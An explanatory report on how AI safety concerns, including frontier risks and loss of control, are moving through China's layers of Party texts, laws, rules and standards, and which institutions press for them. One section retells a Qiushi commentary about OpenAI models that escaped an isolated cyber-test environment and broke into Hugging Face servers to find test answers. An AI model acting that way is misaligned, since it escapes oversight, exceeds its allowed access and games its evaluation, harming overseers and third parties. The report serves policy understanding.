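# How AI Safety Concerns Could Become Binding Rules in China

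## How China makes binding rules, and what it means by AI safety

China governs artificial intelligence through layers of official texts, from decisions of the ruling Communist Party at the top to voluntary technical guidance at the bottom. Only some of these layers bind companies. As of early December 2026, the country had no single statute on AI. Regulators relied on rules for particular uses, such as recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and text-generating chatbots, and on a growing number of technical standards. Chinese scientists, officials and Party publications have begun to discuss openly the severe dangers of the most capable systems, including the danger that people lose control of them. Whether such a warning obliges anyone to act depends on which layer of texts it appears in and on what "AI safety" means there, because the Chinese term covers several different things.

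### The ladder of rules

Three laws from the National People's Congress set most of the hierarchy among China's rules. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) determines who may issue each kind of rule and which kind prevails in a conflict. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) limits the penalties each kind may create. The *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) separates the standards companies must meet from those the state only encourages.

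| Rung | Who issues it | Does it bind companies? | Penalties it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decision | The Party's Central Committee and other leading bodies | Not directly; it sets the direction for the state | None |
| Law | The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, or its Standing Committee | Yes | Any kind, including detention; only a law can define a crime |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Yes | Any administrative penalty except loss of personal freedom |
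| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies | Yes | Warnings, notices of criticism and capped fines, plus details of penalties that a higher text already sets |
| Mandatory national standard | Standards authorities under the State Council | Yes | None of its own; penalties come from the laws and rules behind it |
| Recommended standard | National, industry or local standards bodies | No, though a regulator may lean on it | None |
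| Guidance document | Agencies and technical committees | No | None |

Article 3 of China's Legislation Law places all lawmaking under the Communist Party's leadership. The Party sets its broad course at plenums, meetings of the Central Committee held once or twice a year. In a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, highlighted the July 2024 plenum. In its resolution, the Central Committee proposed oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. The official study materials, co-edited by Xi Jinping and other top leaders, put AI safety alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters as a matter of public safety and national security. Regulators cannot fine a company for ignoring a resolution, because administrative penalties must be based on a law, a regulation or a rule. A resolution takes effect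 through officials, who have to turn it into plans and draft rules.

Laws come next. Only the full NPC passes the basic statutes on crime, civil matters and state institutions, while its Standing Committee passes most other laws. Some subjects, including crimes and their punishments, can be governed only by laws, so no ministry could make it a crime to release a dangerous model. The State Council's administrative regulations, which the premier signs, rank below laws. The State Council may use them to carry out a law or to act within its own constitutional powers, and they can provide for closing a business or revoking a licence. Provinces and cities can pass their own legislation, which ranks below these regulations. Ng points out that China has long tried policies locally before adopting them nationally.

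Most of China's binding AI rules are departmental rules, which rank one level lower. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a departmental rule may not add to anyone's obligations without a basis in a law, or in a regulation, decision or order of the State Council. A ministry would need such a basis to require every developer to test, before release, whether new models can help with biological weapons.

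If an existing law or regulation already penalised the conduct, the ministry could specify penalties in more detail within the range already set, which may be heavy. If none did, it could create a warning, a notice of criticism or a modest fine. The State Council's *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a circular on applying the penalty law, caps such fines at 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000. The cap rises to 200,000 yuan if the breach touches life, health or financial security and has harmful consequences, and anything higher needs the State Council's approval. A developer that skipped the test without causing harm would face the lower cap, a very small sum for a company able to train such a model. The State Council also regards these fines as a stopgap. If a fine has to continue and merits a higher legal footing, the ministry must ask for a law or an administrative regulation.

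All departmental rules have equal rank. When a subject falls under two or more ministries, they must issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation. If two rules conflict, the State Council decides between them.

### How standards acquire force

A standard is a set of technical requirements. Most Chinese standards are voluntary, and only national ones can be mandatory. Nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that does not meet a mandatory standard, according to *Standardization Law*, China Justice Observer's summary of the statute.

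Rules and mandatory standards often work as a pair. On 14 March 2025, four agencies jointly issued a rule requiring AI-generated content to be labelled, and the standards authorities finalised a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, specifying how to label it, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb describes in *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). Both took effect on 1 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* gives the standard in English.

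Recommended standards can also constrain companies, though less obviously. Providers of generative AI must assess the safety of their services before registering them with the internet regulator. Ng explained in 2024 that these self-assessments largely followed a technical document from a standards committee, which was then on its way to becoming a voluntary national standard. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a model cannot launch legally in China without filing with the regulator and passing its standards. A formally voluntary document may therefore determine whether a product reaches the market, which is likely to matter more to a company than a fine of 100,000 yuan.

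Guidance documents are not binding, but they can show where standards are heading. The most important one for AI is the AI Safety Governance Framework ("the Framework"), whose third version came out on 14 September 2026, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, stress that the second version was not binding, and compare it to the voluntary risk framework of the US standards institute NIST. They expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and regulation much faster than the United States does. They point out that the drafters followed the first Framework with a plan for standards within four months, and that some of those standards, on labelling, were in force within a year. That is quick, but labelling fitted the regulator's long-standing interest in online content, an advantage that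 a standard on loss of control would lack.

### Who writes the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has led most of the binding AI rules. China Media Project places it directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the technology industry and many of its standards. In August 2026, its vice minister Xin Guobin said China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency, so it treats AI mainly as a source of growth. The Ministry of Science and Technology plans and funds state research and helps set the rules on research ethics. The Ministry of Justice reviews bills and regulations for the State Council and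 drafts some itself, including the 2023 revision of the law on appeals against official decisions, according to NPC Observer's *Administrative Reconsideration Law of the People’s Republic of China*. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the Framework under CAC guidance and has no power to punish anyone.

### Two senses of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", the prevention of accidents and harm, and "security", protection against attack and, in Chinese official usage, against political threats. On the bilingual cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), *anquan* appears in English as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Sixth Tone in *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024)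 that it is sometimes unclear which sense policy documents and industry papers intend.

In practice a Chinese text on "AI safety" may deal with any of four subjects, or with several at once.

Censorship is the meaning of AI safety that has the most regulation behind it. A standard for generative AI that the CAC released in March 2025 lists 31 safety risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. China Media Project examined sample questions that a body involved in drafting the standard had helped to write, and found that they treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Its researcher then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two gave stock statements about government policy and named no programmes.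 The third recommended some and also praised the government's own work.

The same word also covers data protection and reliability. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported on a state-led safety test for large models that addresses data leaks and "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact. The preface to TC260's Framework 3.0 also discusses cyber attacks, which its drafters expect AI to make more automated and larger in scale, upsetting the balance between attackers and defenders. On loss of control, they write that AI is showing signs of improving itself, and they call for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control.

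Foreign observers disagree about how much weight Chinese AI safety efforts give to catastrophic risk. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on *anquan*, translated in the English version as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, found the pledge strongly similar to foreign thinking about catastrophic risk. China Media Project objects that ten of the seventeen companies also contributed to the standard that lists 31 risks, and that *anquan* probably has the same meaning in both documents, with political security first.

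The two readings can both be right, because they draw on different kinds of documents. The signs of shared concern about catastrophe come mostly from pledges and guidance, while the signs of censorship come mostly from the texts that set the conditions for launching a product. Writing with Matt Sheehan in 2025, Singer accepted that controlling political content has been the core driver of China's binding AI regulations. A legal duty to carry out an *anquan* assessment is therefore not by itself evidence that anyone has checked whether a model could help with weapons.

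### Frontier AI and frontier risks

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The term excludes specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. "Frontier risks" are the severe harms that frontier models could cause or help cause.

One kind is help with weapons of mass destruction. A terrorist group might, for example, use a chatbot to get the expert guidance it lacks for growing a dangerous pathogen. The second Framework gives a similar warning, according to Sheehan and Singer, that extremists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from models that look up documents while composing an answer. Another kind is cyber attacks on a scale that once took a skilled team. A single criminal might, for example, use AI agents to find and exploit flaws in the computer systems of hundreds of hospitals at once.

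Loss of control differs from the other risks because it needs no malicious user. It means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A clear case would be a model that copied itself to outside servers when its operators tried to shut it down, and kept running there. Some cases are milder, and Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, sorts the problem into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. According to Ng, the Chinese standards body TC260 was already suggesting in February 2024 that providers watch for deception, self-replication and self-modification in their models, though it gave them no concrete tests to run.

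Frontier risks already appear in Chinese official texts, by name in guidance and in more general terms in the Party's 2024 resolution. Companies would feel the effects through rules at the levels between these two. Ng thinks regulators could create such a rule without a new statute, by adding a check for bioweapons help to the self-assessments that developers already have to make. A national law could go further and carry real penalties, but it would have to be drafted and passed. The remaining questions are which level frontier risks reach now and what would move them higher.

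## How warnings about AI moved from scientists to the Party leadership

In the spring of 2023 Zeng Yi, who directs a centre on AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed two open letters from American non-profits. The first, in March, called for a pause in training the largest AI systems. The second, the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, ranked the danger of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July Zeng briefed the UN Security Council on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Zeng told the council that the risk of extinction exists in both the short and long term, and that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind".

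China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke for the government at the same meeting. He compared unregulated AI to a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Both sets of remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for international limits on AI. MIRI chose the quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are weak evidence of how common such views are.

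### Scientists who advise the state

That October, two better-connected figures, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yao, of Tsinghua University, had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xue was a prominent Chinese scholar of technology policy. They warned that unchecked progress could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", and they asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

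Xue also chaired the expert committee that advises the Ministry of Science and Technology on AI governance. In September 2021, well before ChatGPT's release, that committee issued a set of ethical norms that included the instruction to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan (2024) points out in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the norms were soft law from a single ministry. But Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 contained almost the same words.

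Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University, had gone further in 2021. Gao and several co-authors described an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses human thinking. Without enough countermeasures, they wrote, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Foreign researchers had argued over this idea for years, but Sheehan was struck by Gao's standing. Gao sat on high-level advisory bodies and, as of 2024, was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI.

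These scientists disagree about how urgent the danger is. At the July 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Gao described human-level general AI as a distant possibility, but Yao and Zhou Bowen, the director of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, wanted research rebalanced towards safety immediately. A year later Yao predicted that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people".

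Sheehan thinks scientists' opinions count for more in China than in the United States, where company executives dominate the debate. Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape policy in public, while academics fill the government's advisory bodies. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes the same point about China's "world of ideas". This shows that the scientists had access to officials, but it is weaker evidence that they changed officials' minds, because ChatGPT and the first international safety summit came in the same months and could have influenced the leadership without them.

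A scientist who warns of extinction does not necessarily want a strict law. At the end of April 2026, Zeng and Xue spoke by video to a panel convened by US senator Bernie Sanders. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* gives their remarks. Zeng said there was still no scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence safe, and that a provably 100% safe AI might be impossible. Asked what China was doing, Xue described a government that acts quickly, accepts some gaps in its rules and fixes them later. Xue said it avoids heavy punishment "except for clear danger to public interest" and never set out to build one overarching system all at once. A model that could help make a pathogen would presumably fall under that exception, but Xue did not say so.

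### The 2024 plenum and the 2025 Politburo session

The Party itself took up AI safety in the resolution of its July 2024 meeting, known as the Third Plenum. The official English version of the clause on AI oversight reads "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", sounds more like an instruction to regulators.

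*Anquan* can mean many things, so the best clue to the clause's meaning is its placement. The drafters grouped it under public safety with disasters and biological risks, as the official study materials did, and covered AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan therefore concludes with some confidence that "AI safety" here refers to large-scale threats to the public, not censorship.

It is harder to tell which threats the leaders had in mind. An official explainer listed AI's risks to jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but left out catastrophic risks. A later opinion piece in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closer to addressing them by calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models controllable. *The Economist*, which MIRI quotes, saw the plenum as Xi's "clearest signal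 yet" that he took the "doomers" seriously. The documents better support Sheehan's more cautious reading that the leadership was planning to act against some large-scale danger but had not said which one.

In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, devoted its 20th collective study session to AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's AI Ambitions* reports that Xi described AI as "a strategic technology" leading a new industrial revolution, and places the session within a drive to dominate future technologies. The sessions are closed, and outsiders see only an official summary. In that summary, Xi also asked for faster work on AI laws and for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, a list of systems that reappeared almost word for word in 2026.

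Chinese leaders often express both ambition and caution about AI in the same session. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that control and growth have been competing goals since 2017, and that the balance between them depends on how advanced policymakers think China's technology is and how well the economy is doing. If they are right, official concern about dangerous AI could fade again should Chinese models fall behind or growth falter.

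### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time. The official English text, Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, has four main points:

1. Countries should share AI openly, including through open source, and use it for growth.
2. They should "strengthen risk-awareness" and keep AI secure and controllable.
3. AI should respect the diversity of civilisations.
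4. Governments should build a common framework for AI, with an important role for the United Nations and help for poorer countries.

Under the second point, Xi called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" so that AI is "always under human control". Near the end, he added that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

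In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of short commentaries, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls that last phrase Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xi had given a similar warning at a Politburo session in January 2026, but about future technologies in general. "Controllable" is an old word in Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) is harder to explain in those ways. Arcesati also noticed that Xi distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which may point to a worry about flaws in the models themselves. Still, Arcesati found no clear sign that Chinese leaders share foreign safety researchers' concern that an AI's goals could diverge from those of its makers.

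Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, says Xi gave safety a prominent place in this speech, whereas leaders used to leave it to the end or mention it only as a formality. Lu attributes the change to stronger Chinese models and the need to reassure foreign customers. While Chinese models lagged, Lu says, officials saw little urgency in the safety of the underlying models. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

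In the speech, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, new centres for applying AI with regional blocs such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He announced no test, agency or deadline for dealing with loss of control. The diplomatic setting helps to explain this. China was launching an intergovernmental body for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai, and preparing for AI talks with the Trump administration, as DW reported.

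### How the Qiushi website explained the OpenAI incident

On 24 July, a week after the speech, the website of the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, carried a commentary on a real case. The piece, signed Zhong Yan, is titled *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), or roughly "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?" It opens with the sentence "What humanity has long worried about has finally happened."

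The case concerned two models from the American company OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model it had not yet released. In Zhong Yan's account, based on OpenAI's disclosure, researchers were measuring how complex a cyber attack the models could carry out. They had relaxed the safety restrictions to find the upper limit, but had kept the models off the open internet. The models exploited a security flaw to escape the isolated test environment. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers to look for it. Zhong Yan compares this to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

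The commentary describes the technical problem surprisingly well. Zhong Yan accepts OpenAI's explanation that the models had no malice and were pursuing a narrow goal too single-mindedly, and retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips. Zhong Yan concludes that an AI can act unsafely even when everything it says has been checked and found safe, because an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a route its designers never imagined. The lesson also applies to China, where most binding rules on AI grew out of controls on online content, though Zhong Yan does not make that connection.

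Zhong Yan also reports that experts disagree. Hinton put the chance of AI escaping control completely at 10 to 20%, while Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thought people who feared an AI takeover were projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong Yan sides with those who see a real risk.

Zhong Yan blames the incident on the United States, arguing that Washington lets the market lead and pays too little attention to safety. Zhong Yan also criticizes the European Union for rules so strict that they hold back innovation. But the events in the commentary do not fully support blaming the American approach. OpenAI's researchers had relaxed the safeguards on purpose, and their test environment had a hole in it. A Chinese laboratory running the same test could make the same mistake, and Zhong Yan mentions no Chinese rule that would prevent it.

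The requests at the end are more useful. Zhong Yan repeats Xi's list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and asks leading AI companies everywhere to add guardrails to their models. Zhong Yan is more specific about AI agents, asking developers to limit what an agent may decide and do, keep its actions traceable and warn of risks. A regulator could fairly easily turn these requests into duties, but they were a website commentator's suggestions, and no company had to follow them.

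### The Qing Yuan essay

The starkest official warning so far appeared on 16 November 2026 in issue 22 of *Qiushi* itself, in an essay under the name Qing Yuan titled *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), or "How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance". In language similar to that of the 2023 open letters, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion, and that it could even create a major safety risk that threatens human survival.

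*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The post also gives reasons for caution. Some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), the term for "intelligence explosion", in the looser sense of a burst of intelligence, which would make the sentence less of a reference to self-improving machines. Others may see the essay as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. The looser translation would not change the words about diverging goals and human survival.

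The warning is one sentence in a long essay. It comes last in a list of cross-border dangers, after faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then gives far more space to inequality between countries, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries hold 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Much of the rest is about why international rules are slow, fragmented and poorly enforced. Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries" of using export controls to split the AI supply chain, plainly a complaint about Washington.

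Qing Yuan wants countries to develop and share tools for detecting risks, tracing software flaws and spotting deepfakes. The rules Qing Yuan proposes would be flexible, let each country choose its own model of regulation, and include safety "red lines" that nobody may cross. Qing Yuan also repeats Xi's list of laws and warning systems, and calls for aid to poorer countries and closer alignment of national standards. Because the great powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan argues that cooperation should begin with less sensitive areas such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

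These proposals do not adequately address the danger of models that escape their developers' control. Qing Yuan does not define the red lines or suggest how to tell whether a model has crossed one. Starting with weather and disease may well build trust, but it leaves the gravest risk for later. The essay does not call for a Chinese statute on frontier AI or for a slowdown.

On 27 November the *Qiushi* website published a shorter version, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), without the sentence about human survival. The omission is weak evidence of a retreat, because the editors reprinted only the final part of the essay, on remedies, and linked to the original.

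### Reading official language

Much of this record could be diplomacy. Zhang Jun was addressing the Security Council, and Xi was addressing foreign leaders. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI at Britain's safety summit in November 2023, but Sheehan notes that the declaration imposed no new requirements and that Beijing had long feared being excluded from international rule-making. The Qing Yuan essay came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. After the meeting, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. A government preparing for such talks has reason to express concern about AI even if it isn't worried.

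Official outlets can also be scornful when the warnings come from Americans. In September 2026, after the head of the US developer Anthropic called for slower progress, China rebuffed what it saw as "fearmongering", according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026). The columnist argued that Beijing's more immediate fear was that people would use AI to tear society apart. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published by the Party-run *Global Times*, Chinese experts treated both sides of the American debate as ways of containing China.

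Two months later, the Party's theory journal printed a warning about human survival. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the official texts calling for human control of AI do not call for slower development. Outside official circles, there was less hostility to a slowdown. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that people in Chinese technology and policy circles were sceptical of the idea but did not reject it, much like their American counterparts.

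The plenum decision is the hardest of these statements to explain as diplomacy. The Central Committee wrote it as a programme for Chinese officials and put the passage on AI in a section on public safety, where an empty gesture to foreigners would have served little purpose. That makes it better evidence of intent than the Qing Yuan essay, even though its language is much milder. The January 2026 Politburo session deserves weight for the same reason, since Xi was speaking to fellow leaders when he raised loss of control.

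The phrase "always under human control" passed from the science ministry's advisers in 2021 to Xi's initiative in 2023 and his speech in 2026. The third AI Safety Governance Framework used Xi's wording two months after the speech. In early September 2026, China's AI regulator was flagging loss of control and biological risks, according to a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. An official who wants to work on loss of control can now cite the top leader, which was not possible in 2021, although the repetition may be only ritual.

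Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, writes in the DigiChina forum that officials at the Shanghai conference used careful language that companies will interpret and may benefit from following. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China makes the forum's firmest prediction. She expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what developers may release at all. She based this on the speech, which contains no such requirements.

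Sheehan suggested in 2024 that a more demanding indicator would be whether the state creates or strengthens institutions for frontier safety, and whether regulators write the evaluations that Chinese laboratories already perform into binding rules for developers.

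## The organisations that press for AI safety rules

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of eight universities, laboratories and think tanks, is the closest thing China has to a new national institution for frontier safety. Its founders launched it in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. CnAISDA has no power over companies. Its members have more influence individually, because some of them advise ministries, test models or organise the industry's voluntary pledges. These activities are the main ways that people outside the regulators bring frontier risks into policy.

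### CnAISDA's members, tasks and resources

DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists the members:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- three research laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two think tanks under MIIT: the China Center for Information Industry Development, and CAICT, short for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology

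Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been the organisation's main public spokesperson. Its leading experts include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Zhou Bowen. It had not announced a director when it launched.

CnAISDA mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes, and it also advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, June 2025) found no sign of dedicated staff, research teams or a budget. Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

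CnAISDA's legal position is just as weak. Fu said the founders had government support, but no official confirmed this publicly until July 2025, when Huo Fupeng, head of an innovation centre at the NDRC, did so at the World AI Conference. This support does not let CnAISDA issue rules or demand to inspect a model before its release.

In the launch document, the founders made ambitious proposals about AI risks. They called for "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks" and wanted the international community to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. They addressed the proposals to the world at large and set no duties for Chinese developers.

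CnAISDA's more recent work is more technical but still consists largely of meetings. In July 2026 it held a closed workshop for more than 70 people, including science officials from foreign embassies (Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, 2026, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"*). Yao named misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and the erosion of human thinking as the main risks. Other speakers presented safety benchmarks and a model for grading the maturity of an organisation's safety work.

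### How the founders got their institute

Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describe CnAISDA's founders as "policy entrepreneurs", people who use their standing and contacts to get an idea onto the government's agenda. By their account, Chinese scientists who already worked with foreign colleagues began to want an AI safety institute after Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. Several said so at a conference in Beijing in June 2024, after the American researcher Max Tegmark raised the subject. A month later the Third Plenum called for oversight of AI safety, and some people took this as a sign that the leadership might be receptive to the idea.

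Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then bid to become the national institute, and some had websites that seemed to announce that they already were. Zeng Yi launched a "Chinese AI Safety Network" and later led a separate institute for the city of Beijing. The government chose a network instead of a single institute, so it did not have to choose between the rivals. The network's listed members included Zeng's employer, the Institute of Automation, but not Zeng's Beijing institute.

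The founders and the state probably wanted different things. Singer and colleagues think the founders are sincerely worried about catastrophe, while the government supports them mainly because it wants to take part in international discussions. Those discussions did not always include China. In November 2024 the United States convened the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes, and China was not among the network's ten members.

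The founders' influence on policy at home is harder to show. Singer and colleagues suggest that they may have influenced Xi's call in April 2025 for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The timing fits, since the launch document had included a call for early warning thresholds two months before. But the government had also added AI safety that February to the dangers that must be monitored under its national emergency plan, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Xi's call could therefore have come from disaster planners instead.

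Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist and former university president, had more direct access, and briefed the Politburo at the April 2025 session. Three months later, at the World AI Conference, Zheng warned that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports. It is not known whether Zheng told the Politburo the same thing. That July, Yao and the visiting Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo.

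### Whether CnAISDA is more than a diplomatic front

Soon after the launch, Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* dismissed CnAISDA as a loose network and "not even a concrete organization". CnAISDA's significance would be doubtful without an agenda, authority or money. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later AI Frontiers article by the Carnegie authors, raised the possibility that it was "mostly talk". Many observers had expected the plenum's oversight system to produce a body that tested frontier models, but CnAISDA was instead a platform for meeting foreigners. The article concluded that it had taken little substantive action.

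Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended the 2026 conference, thinks these critics were looking for the wrong thing. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he argues that the Chinese government usually spreads responsibility for a strategic technology over several overlapping institutions, as it has with semiconductors and biotechnology. On this view, China's equivalent of a safety institute is the whole group of laboratories, universities and standards bodies. Institutions in Shanghai build the tools for testing models, while scholars in Beijing work out which risks to test for and why.

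Triolo's reply answers the complaint that nothing is happening, but it leaves open whether Shanghai AI Laboratory has any authority over AI companies. Triolo concedes that there is little public evidence that the laboratory can demand early access to models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether a regulator approves those models. The laboratory also trains its own models, so it would be judging competitors.

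Alvin Wang Graylin, who visited the same conference, was more pessimistic. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. AI companies treated it as a compliance matter, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Together, Graylin's and Triolo's observations indicate that the people most concerned about frontier risks work in institutes with no power to compel anyone, while the regulators who have that power deal mostly with content.

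### Five routes into government

CAICT has the most direct route to binding rules because it belongs to a ministry, MIIT. It runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a large industry body. A former MIIT vice minister chairs the alliance's strategic committee, and a serving MIIT official attended its plenary meeting in February 2026, according to SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards. CAICT's main result is the company pledges that the alliance published in December 2024. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, has also warned publicly that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

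But an organisation with access to a ministry may not treat AI risks as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that future general AI could escape control. The think tank gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it considered a loss of control unlikely in the near term.

Xue Lan leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and is an outside adviser to the State Council, a valuable connection for anyone who wants a binding rule. The result most easily traced to Xue is still the 2021 ethical norms, which require human control. The CnAISDA network uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number, making the university the closest thing it has to a headquarters.

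Zeng Yi sits on the ministry committee that issued the 2021 norms. His Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance acts as a safety institute for the city government. In February 2026 its researchers released *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for frontier risks. Triolo notes that this work covers autonomous agents, robots, AI used in science, and catastrophic and even existential risks. A regulator could use such tests in a rule, which is difficult with a general warning about extinction.

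In the speech that confirmed support for CnAISDA, Huo of the NDRC singled out Shanghai AI Laboratory's "45-degree law" as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. The law holds that safety should improve as fast as capability, so that progress follows a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. The laboratory's main results are the risk management framework it wrote with Concordia AI and the tests based on that framework.

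Concordia AI has no official role, and its route to influencing the rules is the least direct. It works with the state-backed laboratory in Shanghai and holds a safety forum at the World AI Conference, where Zhou and Xue appeared in 2026. It also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which independently evaluates leading models. The second version came out in July 2026. Concordia AI both campaigns for AI safety in China and reports on the field, so it has some interest in making the field look active, but it is often frank in its newsletter about how vague official plans and company pledges are.

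### The companies' safety commitments

The industry alliance published its Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. The 17 signatories included most of the country's leading developers:

- **Large technology companies:** Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Ant and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine
- **Developers of large language models:** DeepSeek, Zhipu (now also known as Z.AI), MiniMax and 01.AI
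- **Other AI and security companies:** iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm and 360
- **Telecoms:** China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was not on the list.

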